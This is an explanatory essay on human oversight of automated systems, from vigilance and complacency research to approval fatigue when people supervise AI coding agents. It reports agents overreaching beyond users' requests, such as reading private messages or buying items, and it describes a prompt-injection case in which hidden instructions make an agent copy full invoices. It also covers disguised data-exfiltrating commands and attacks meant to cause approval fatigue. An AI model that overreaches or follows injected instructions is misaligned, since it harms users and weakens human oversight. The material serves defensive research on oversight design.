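In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why people's attention seemed to flag during long watches. In experiments he published in 1948, participants watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour watch. They also took longer to respond.

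Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks and feedback reduced it. Amphetamines or a telephone call during the watch also helped for a short time.

There are two main explanations for the decrement. The underload account is that too little happens to keep the person alert. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, a study of brain activity during partially automated driving, describes this as low arousal caused by too little work. The depletion account is that watching constantly for something unpredictable is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than they recover.

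The two accounts lead to opposite predictions about a more demanding watch, which should help people who are underloaded but harm people whose resources are running out. In a 40-minute simulated drive in a partially automated car, participants looked for hazards that represented possible failures of the automation. They detected fewer hazards when it was harder to predict where one would appear, or when there were more events to check. They also got worse over time and reported high workload and stress. These results fit depletion better than underload.

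But a telephone call offers little rest, so its effect on Mackworth's participants fits underload better. Both accounts may be partly right. In *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025), 43.8% of the test operators of driverless taxis said they felt bored and tired after an hour. The researchers attribute this to long periods of inactivity and the need for constant attention, one cause from each account.

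### Watching automation that usually works

Mackworth's participants looked for signals themselves, but an automated system does most of the work, and its supervisor has to notice when it fails.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with varying reliability.

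This is automation complacency, checking an automated system too little because it seems to be working. Some people in the constant group had a consistently unreliable routine, so frequent failures may not be enough to keep people watching. Changes in reliability may matter more, because they give people a reason to keep checking.

When participants had nothing to do except monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other work to do. Spending less time on a task that the automation usually handles can be sensible, unless the failures are serious enough to justify more checking.

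The result for people who only monitored seems to conflict with Mackworth's, since his participants had no other task either. The malfunctions may have been easier to see than a double step of the pointer, and the sessions were much shorter than two hours.

Undark's *The Real Flaw in Tesla's Autopilot* (2016) describes another flight simulation, lasting half an hour, in which people caught more of the automation's failures in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10. Undark takes this as a sign that vigilance falls the longer a system works without error. But by the last 10 minutes the participants had also been watching for longer, so they could simply have been getting tired.

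*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The Army's attempt to reduce Patriot crews' excessive trust through training may therefore not be enough.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Automation can also make the supervisor less able to help after noticing a failure. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. In the industrial plants she mainly wrote about, the remaining work was usually monitoring the automation and taking over when it failed.

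Taking over requires skill, and people lose skills they do not use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

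Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people running a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for the plant's current state. Someone who has to take over from automation immediately can't do this.

Having a person check a computer's decisions can be contradictory when the computer was installed because it makes those decisions better than a person. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible", so automatic alarms are needed. But then someone has to notice if the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee their attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

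Mackworth's participants still detected many signals after their accuracy fell by 10%, so his results don't show that monitoring is "humanly impossible". But they waited only minutes for a signal and did no harm by missing one, whereas a safety driver may wait months before needing to take over and may kill someone by failing to.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise in a simulator. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need people, may require the most spending on training. Her argument about skill applies less to today's safety drivers, who learned to drive in ordinary cars, than it would to later supervisors who had never done the task themselves. Bainbridge saw the same risk in plants where former manual operators were monitoring the first automated systems, since the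 operators who followed them would lack that experience.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the safety driver had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel about a third of a mile.

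| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The safety driver looked down again |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detected the pedestrian, about 350 feet ahead |
| 3.9 seconds | The car left a curve, and an attentive driver would have had the pedestrian in view |
| About 2 seconds | Last chance to stop in time with full braking |
| About 1 second | The safety driver looked up |
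| 0.02 seconds | The safety driver began to steer left |

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car depended on the driver's attention because Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving to avoid possible radar interference. Uber's software would brake in an emergency only if it could prevent the collision, not just to reduce the impact. In Volvo's simulations, its standard braking system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of how she might have moved.

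Uber had a camera pointed at the safety driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine, but many other cases could have gone unnoticed. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the videos of the driver in the Tempe crash. She had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a reward for her performance in late 2017.

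About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person had recorded unusual events, and could also spot a hazard or remind the driver to watch the road. After the change, the driver had to record the events on a tablet, which meant occasionally looking away.

The NTSB called the driver's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That may be right, but we can't tell from one crash whether the car's reliability led her to watch television or whether she would have done so in any monotonous job. She also behaved differently from Mackworth's participants, who missed signals on a dial they were supposed to be watching continuously. A camera can detect that a driver is looking away, but it is much harder to tell when someone is looking at the road without taking it in.

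After the crash, Uber put a second crew member back in its cars. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the moment a car asks the driver to take control. This suits Level 3 cars, in which drivers are allowed to do something else until the car prompts them. According to *When Context Dominates* (2026), the driver then has to regain awareness of the situation, interpret the request and get back to the controls. Drivers who were busy with another task tend to respond more slowly.

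*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, considers takeover time together with takeover performance and the time budget, which is how long the driver has before the situation becomes critical. Performance matters because a driver could take the wheel within a second but steer into the next lane. Average times can also mislead, because the slowest drivers are at greatest risk. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) notes that people vary greatly in how well they maintain the attention needed to respond promptly.

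Takeover times measured in this way don't apply directly to safety drivers in test cars, who often have to notice the danger without being asked to take over. In Tempe, a driver who first saw the pedestrian as the car left the curve would have had 1.9 seconds to recognise the danger and brake. An alarm when the sensors first detected her would have given the driver 3.5 seconds, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Even an immediate alarm may come too late, as in the Pony.ai crash described earlier.

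Bainbridge proposed that designers provide a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within a few seconds, whatever it costs. If they can't, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued that they should not build the system.

### Tesla drivers who responded in time

The main contrary evidence comes from *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), in which Fridman and colleagues recorded Tesla drivers, who used the Autopilot driver-assistance system for 34.8% of their miles. The researchers reviewed 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, identified 8,729 "tricky situations" and judged that the driver had responded in time in every one.

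A summary by a Slashdot reader, Rei, in *MIT Study*, gives a slightly lower count of 8,682 situations over 323,384 total miles, only some of them driven on Autopilot. There was about one situation for every 13 Autopilot miles. The driver acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of situations and responded quickly after it developed in another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% were classed as "other".

If the situations were independent, these results would still be consistent with a true miss rate as high as about 1 in 2,900, or one miss every 38,000 miles or so on Autopilot. That would be a good record for one driver but could add up to many misses across a large fleet.

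A more serious problem is that Fridman and colleagues looked for tricky situations only among disengagements. If a driver failed to notice a danger and was lucky, Autopilot could have stayed on, and the study would not have counted the case. The study is therefore good evidence that these drivers' takeovers were timely, but it doesn't measure their catch rate.

The sample may also have been unusually careful. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* points out that many participants were volunteers recruited partly through Tesla forums, and that others drove MIT's cars after screening and extra training. All the participants knew cameras were recording them, although one who commented on Rei's summary reported rarely thinking about it. The critic acknowledges that earlier disputes with Fridman may have influenced the article, but the objections to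 the sample are sound.

MIT researchers later found that drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on, InsideEVs reported. The researchers studied drivers' glances around the time of 290 takeovers and said there was not enough evidence to call such systems unsafe. This is compatible with Fridman's result, since drivers can look away more often and still almost always look back in time.

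Some owners describe much longer lapses. In interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, one said they had gone 44 miles on Autopilot without looking up. Another said they would look away for 15 to 20 seconds to answer an email, but had also read a newspaper on a phone while driving an ordinary Honda.

Studies of whether automation tires drivers need a good comparison with manual driving. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* found that automation's apparent effect on fatigue depended on the comparison condition. When the control condition was strong, automation seemed to cause less fatigue than some earlier research and online videos of sleeping drivers suggest.

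### Does attention get worse as systems improve?

The NTSB cites earlier research in which people were worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely failed. According to Rei's summary, the study of Tesla drivers suggested that they stayed vigilant partly because tricky situations were common enough to keep them from trusting the system too much.

Drivers' accounts support this explanation. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system described unexpected manoeuvres as "wake-up calls" that made them supervise more closely. One felt they had to rebuild trust after each software update. These accounts are self-reported, though, and drivers might not have noticed their own lapses.

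Other evidence makes it less certain that frequent trouble keeps people alert. Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency in a group that included people with consistently unreliable automation. The driver of Uber's unfinished test vehicle had reason to expect it to fail, but she still watched television. Fridman and colleagues did not compare otherwise similar drivers using more and less reliable systems, so they could not establish that frequent trouble caused the alertness they saw.

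Even if attention gets worse, the overall risk may fall, because it depends on both how often the system fails and the share of failures that the supervisor misses. The earlier formula for bad actions that pass, e·(1 − h), also works per mile, with the failure rate in place of e. The numbers below are invented.

| System fails once every | Supervisor misses | One missed failure every |
|---|---|---|
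| 10 miles | 0.1% of failures | 10,000 miles |
| 1,000 miles | 10% | 10,000 miles |
| 1,000 miles | 50% | 2,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 100% | 100,000 miles |

From the first row to the second, the system becomes a hundred times more reliable, but the supervisor misses a hundred times as large a share of its failures, so the system is no safer. In the third row, the more reliable system is five times as dangerous as the original. In the last row, nobody is watching, but the system fails so rarely that it is ten times safer than the original. If the hypothesis is right, the most dangerous stage may be in the middle, when a system is reliable enough for people to stop watching but still fails often enough to need watching.

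To test this, researchers could follow the same drivers on the same roads as the software improves, and measure how often the drivers look away and how many failures they miss. Drivers may pay more attention just after an update because the system feels unfamiliar, so researchers would have to wait for this to wear off. They would also need drivers who kept the old version, to separate the effects of better software and more experience.

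Making a system fail more often would be a poor way to keep its operators alert. Bainbridge warned that they would stop trusting it, and cited an experiment in which people made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer only added to their work. Harmless test events might avoid some of this.

### Keeping supervisors attentive

Cameras that monitor drivers can miss inattention. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examined two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free driver-assistance system, hit stationary vehicles at highway speeds. According to CNN (2026), neither the drivers nor the automation braked or tried to steer away, and the driver-monitoring systems did not detect glances away from the road.

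The NTSB found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes, and called for monitoring that detects distraction better. But it also found that the Philadelphia driver was drunk, probably using a phone and driving about 27 mph over the speed limit. A better camera might have detected the distraction, but the driver would still have been too drunk to take over safely.

Touch signals may help people monitor systems that rarely need them. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitored automated ground and aerial vehicles for rare hazards. Touch signals such as vibration, alone or combined with visual signals, improved their awareness without increasing their workload, compared with visual signals alone. Awareness was measured with a rating scale, which is weaker evidence than a higher share of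 hazards detected would be.

Giving each supervisor more vehicles would leave less time for boredom, but it can also slow their responses. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), remote operators helped automated vehicles through road works. They took longer to attend to requests as they handled more vehicles. Average waits were longest with four vehicles at once, and some operators coped much better than others. A company that sets workloads according to its average operator could therefore leave some vehicles waiting too long.

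## What happens when people are asked to approve too often?

People who have to approve a long series of mostly harmless actions tend to approve harmful ones too. In Anthropic's planted-command test, mentioned earlier, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A safety driver may go weeks without having to act, but a programmer supervising a coding agent may answer dozens of requests a day and nearly always approves them (97% of the time in Claude Code). The more requests people get, the more they approve without reading, a habit called approval fatigue.

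People may also miss dangerous requests because so few requests are dangerous, not just because there are many to review. Suppose an agent sends a programmer 1,000 requests a day, one of them dangerous. If the programmer works half a day, 500 requests arrive, but on average the share of dangerous ones is still 1 in 1,000. If a filter instead removes 900 harmless requests, 100 arrive and the share rises to 1 in 100. If people catch more of the dangerous requests after filtering, the reason could be the smaller number of requests or the larger share of dangerous ones.

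### Why people miss rare targets

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with volunteers who searched for tools in images resembling luggage X-rays. The miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of images as when they appeared in 50%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Wolfe describes a similar comparison with guns and knives in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. People missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and about 40% when 2% did.

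The vigilance decrement described earlier involves signals that appear and then disappear. In these searches, the image stayed on the screen until the person answered, as a permission request does, and people still missed more targets.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people needed much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, but found no reliable change in how well people could tell targets from other objects. In the earlier formula, the catch rate h and the false refusal rate f both fall. If dangerous commands become rarer, a falling veto rate could therefore exaggerate how much safer the agent has become.

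The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. This feedback usually confirmed that there had been nothing to find. A programmer who approves a command and sees nothing go wrong gets similar feedback. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. But Caruso and colleagues expect nearly all future studies to find a shift in the same direction.

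Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a single session and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six. The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, which may have made them look harder, although no patient's care depended on it.

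A rate of 1 in 1,000 is lower than in most of these experiments. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items (summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They seemed to respond to how often each item appeared, though they also had less practice with the rarest ones. This could matter for coding agents, because a particular kind of dangerous command, such as one that uploads passwords, is rarer than dangerous commands as a whole.

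Reading a command differs from finding a knife in a picture, since someone can see every character of a command and still not understand what it does. The visual experiments are good evidence that people will miss a larger share of harmful commands when such commands are rare, but they are poor evidence of how large the increase will be.

### Alerts that doctors and nurses ignore

Hospitals have had a similar problem, called alert fatigue, for decades. People respond less to warnings when they get too many, especially false or useless ones. In reviews of medication software, clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

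*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013, these clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Those who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Accepting a reminder means heeding it, so the equivalent for someone overseeing a coding agent is refusing a dangerous command.

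Part of this drop may have nothing to do with attention. Suppose a clinician receives three reminders per visit, close to the median in the study, and only one is useful. A perfectly attentive clinician accepts that one, for an acceptance rate of a third. If a fourth, useless reminder is added, the same clinician's rate falls to a quarter, a relative drop of 25%. Ancker and colleagues could not check which reminders were useful, and they acknowledge that clinicians often have good reasons to override them.

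Repetition had a separate effect. About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in this share. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference.

Clinicians did not steadily lose interest in new reminders either. Of the six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak and then a drop, probably because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But Ancker and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. There is therefore stronger evidence that too many useless alerts at once do harm than that people tire of a single alert over months.

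Some hospital staff respond to false alarms by switching the alarms off, much as some programmers bypass permission checks. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. The effects were negative in 30 of them, and in some cases staff had disabled or avoided the alarms.

### How many warnings are real?

A coding tool could require approval only for commands that look suspicious. This would greatly reduce the number of requests, but most of the remaining ones could still be false alarms.

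If 100 out of 100,000 commands are dangerous, a warning system that catches 89% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's automatic check did in one test, flags 89 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 safe commands, it produces 999 false warnings. Only 89 of the 1,088 warnings, or about 8%, are real.

In general, if a share e of commands is dangerous, and the system flags a share c of the dangerous commands and a share w of the safe ones, then:

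share of warnings that are real = e·c / (e·c + (1 − e)·w)

The result depends heavily on w, which is assumed to be 1%. Anthropic measured 0.4% for an early version of its full check and 8.5% for the check's faster first stage, using 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. Only w changes in the table, except in the last row, where the system asks about everything.

| Safe commands flagged | Warnings per 100,000 commands | Real warnings | Share that are real |
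|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 489 | 89 | 18% |
| 1% | 1,088 | 89 | 8% |
| 8.5% | 8,581 | 89 | 1% |
| All of them | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

People may ignore most of these warnings because the warnings are unreliable. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, in which people respond to an alarm about as often as it turns out to be right. Someone who blocked 8% of the flagged commands in the second row, but couldn't tell real warnings from false ones, would stop only about 7 of the 89 dangerous commands.

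The 11 dangerous commands that the filter misses run without anyone being asked to approve them. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how careful people are without it. People who would catch 13.6% of dangerous commands when asked about everything need to catch only 15.3% of the flagged ones to do equally well with the filter (0.89 × 15.3% = 13.6%). But someone who would catch 95% when asked about everything will do worse with the filter, because it flags only 89% of dangerous commands.

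*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire as requests accumulate. In the model, a guard that sends more actions to a person can be less safe than one that sends fewer. This result comes from assumptions about fatigue, not from a study of people. In practice, the best number of requests would depend on how quickly real reviewers tire.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

For the planted-command test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved the planted command. Overall, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier approval requests.

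With this many testers, chance could have moved the 13.6% by only about two percentage points in either direction. The figure is a less certain guide to everyday work, because the testers were not protecting their own projects. Anyone who guessed that the environment was disposable had little reason to be careful, unlike a programmer with years of work on the same computer.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, as it did in the 97% approval rate from the same announcement. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands or give the number of testers who encountered one late in a session. Independent researchers would need the commands to repeat the test and the number of testers to judge how precise the 5% is.

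The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment compared different people and could not show whether anyone became less careful. Those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Suppose that half the testers are careful and always have a 30% chance of refusing a dangerous command, while the other half are hasty and always have a 4% chance. Early in the session, the average refusal rate is 17%. If only 1 in 26 of the people who reach the fiftieth request are careful, the average there is 5%, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Careful testers would have to be far less likely than hasty ones to reach the fiftieth request for this to explain the whole fall, so some real loss of attention seems likely. Researchers could find out by planting several dangerous commands in each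 session and comparing each person's early and late answers.

Even that would not show that the number of requests caused the decline. After 50 harmless requests in a row, a tester has done more work, but danger may also seem rarer. To separate these effects, researchers could give two groups the same number of requests but plant dangerous commands more often in one. If the decline were smaller in that group, the rarity of danger would be part of the cause.

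### A game with more threats

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports a much larger but less controlled test, a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Across over 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, players caught about 66% of the threats on average, nearly five times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

The low-prevalence effect may explain some of the gap, because about 34% of the commands in the game were threats. But players also knew that their task was to spot threats, and they refused many safe commands. For example, they blocked a routine command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time. Misses rose towards the end of a run, but an average run had only about ten decisions, and players may have been rushing to beat the clock. The game is therefore weak evidence about fatigue over a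 working day.

The game is more informative about which dangers people fail to recognise. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that went beyond the agent's task, such as reading a file of passwords. The worst result was for "npm run analyze", which players approved 64.7% of the time. The name suggests a routine check, but the script behind it sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script in the log just above the request, so players who approved it either didn't read the script or didn't understand it. Cutting the number of requests might get more people to read such scripts, but it wouldn't help them understand what they read.

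People may also not notice when their attention slips. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 people interviewed about everyday AI use could describe supervising AI less closely, but they did not necessarily notice it as it happened.

### Do fewer requests help?

The most direct experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), found no benefit. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The table compares three ways of handling permission.

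| How the assistant got permission | Requests per person | Share of requests that were overreach | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 18 | 39% | 60% |
| A model approved some actions and asked about the rest | 10 | 70% | 54% |
| Followed the user's own rules: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 52% | 40% |

With the model, people received eight fewer requests, and the share of requests that were overreach nearly doubled. They still blocked slightly less overreach than people who answered every request, though the difference could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence against reducing requests in general. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, and even an overreach rate of 39% is hundreds of times higher than 1 in 1,000. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra actions, since at least 84% in every group approved a call to the airport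 to confirm the flight.

The group that wrote its own rules did worst, mainly because people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who answered every request. Writing the rules may have already made them feel protected. But Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

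Learning rules from past approvals could make the problem worse. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. For example, if a programmer approves ten commands without reading them, the tool might stop asking about that kind of command, even though the programmer never decided to allow it.

An attacker could also manipulate the number of requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause this fatigue. For example, an attacker could make an agent send dozens of harmless requests before the harmful one, which would tire the user and make harmful requests seem rarer.

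### Do clearer requests help?

The evidence for better explanations is more encouraging. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless by themselves. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Malicious instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, but the problem is in the earlier copying step.

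Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four designs:

| What people saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
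| The same facts, organised to explain the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

From the first design to the last, the catch rate rose from 45% to about 76%, while the false refusal rate rose from about 8% to 14%. Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Explaining the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 people per design, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. People did no better with the explanation when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps.

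Harmful requests were far more common here than in ordinary use, so people would probably catch a smaller share of them at work. Answering 100 requests a day would also take about 27 minutes with the short descriptions and about 55 with the full explanations. Programmers might read full explanations for five important requests, but they would probably stop reading them if all 100 requests had one.

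Reports of real damage suggest that both the number and the clarity of requests matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request had not made the command's effect clear (some involved both). Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't be used to calculate how often either weakness leads to harm.

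### Planting test cases to keep people alert

Airports use fake threats to train and monitor screeners. Software inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such tests also help people find real targets. The 102 participants looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 test displays that contained a T and gave feedback on those, people found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays.

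The benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common, and it was greatest for targets that resembled the test cases. So a company that planted only fake deletion commands might help its programmers catch deletions but not stolen passwords. It would also need to be careful about estimating the catch rate from the fakes, because frequent tests could make people more alert.

Simpler remedies have worked less well. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, so locking the "approve" button for a few seconds may not be enough. Double screening, in which two people check each case, reduced the effect in one study but not in another. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases did not improve detection over double screening. For a coding agent, a second reviewer would double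 the human work, while planted commands would add only a few requests.

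## How do agents learn from interventions?

An agent learns from being stopped only if developers record the intervention, work out what it means and change the agent accordingly. Supervisors' behavior is hard to interpret because a takeover may come too late to show which action was at fault, and a supervisor who does nothing may be satisfied or may not be watching.

### Where the learning takes place

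When a user refuses a coding agent's action, the refusal becomes part of the text that the language model works from, so the agent can try something else in the same session. The model itself stays the same, and the next session normally starts without that text. To make a correction last, the user or the tool can save it as a rule or a note. Claude Code's standing permissions work this way, as does the driving function described earlier that carried a driver's speed changes over to the next drive.

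Developers can also use interventions to train a new version of the agent, which changes its behaviour for everyone but takes longer. In the letter to Senator Markey, Interiano wrote that Aurora records its remote assistance sessions and reviews them to improve its product or its internal policies. So an answer about one road closure might eventually change the software in every truck, or it might change only the instructions for staff.

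According to *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people may not be able to tell which of their corrections changed a robot if it is updated in batches. Someone who sees the effect of a correction immediately can check whether the robot has learned the right lesson.

### Why copying an expert fails on long tasks

The simplest way to train an agent from human behaviour, called behavioural cloning, is to record an expert and train the agent to choose the same action in each situation. This works as long as the agent stays in situations like those in the recordings. But a good driver rarely drifts towards the verge, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. A small steering error therefore takes the car into a situation less like those in the recordings, where the agent is likely to make a larger error.

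*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how fast such errors can add up. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the agent departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in situations that the expert would encounter. The agent's total loss can then exceed the expert's by as much as εT². With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, that is 0.01 × 100² = 100. This is also the maximum total loss for 100 steps, so the agent could fail at almost every step.

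An agent that can't recover from its first mistake can make many more. If it has a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step, and gets every step wrong after that, it will make about 37 mistakes in 100 steps on average. If it could recover immediately each time, it would average one.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The agent first learns from the expert's recordings. It then attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The developers add these labels to the earlier data, retrain the agent on everything and repeat. This way, the agent learns what to do after its own mistakes.

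If the agent's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost over T steps is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything afterwards. When u is 1, the limit for 100 steps and a 1% error rate is 1 instead of 100.

This improvement depends on the expert being able to recover from the agent's mistakes within a few steps. If one wrong action sends a car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the limit is εT² again. The comparison also assumes the same ε in both cases, but matching the expert may be harder in the wider range of situations the agent reaches itself. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds that DAgger's theory doesn't guarantee good performance from a limited amount of data.

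### Learning from takeovers

DAgger can be awkward for people. In its purest form, it requires a driver to turn a steering wheel that has no effect on the car, so that the system can record what they would have done. People steer partly by seeing how the car responds, so their labels may get worse without that feedback.

In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the agent drives until the person thinks the car is in danger. The person then steers the car back to safety and returns control. The algorithm adds only the person's actions during the takeover to the training data.

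Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behavioural cloning in a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Each method started with 10,000 recorded human actions and added up to 2,000 in each of five rounds. The finished agents then drove roughly a kilometre each. The HG-DAgger agent had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger agent had one collision and left the road once, and the behavioural cloning agent had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers acknowledge that this was too little driving to be conclusive, although HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily in simulation.

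They also say the method is unsuitable if people can't quickly recognise and respond to danger. The earlier evidence on attention suggests this could become a problem as the agent improves, because supervisors may respond more slowly when they rarely have to intervene.

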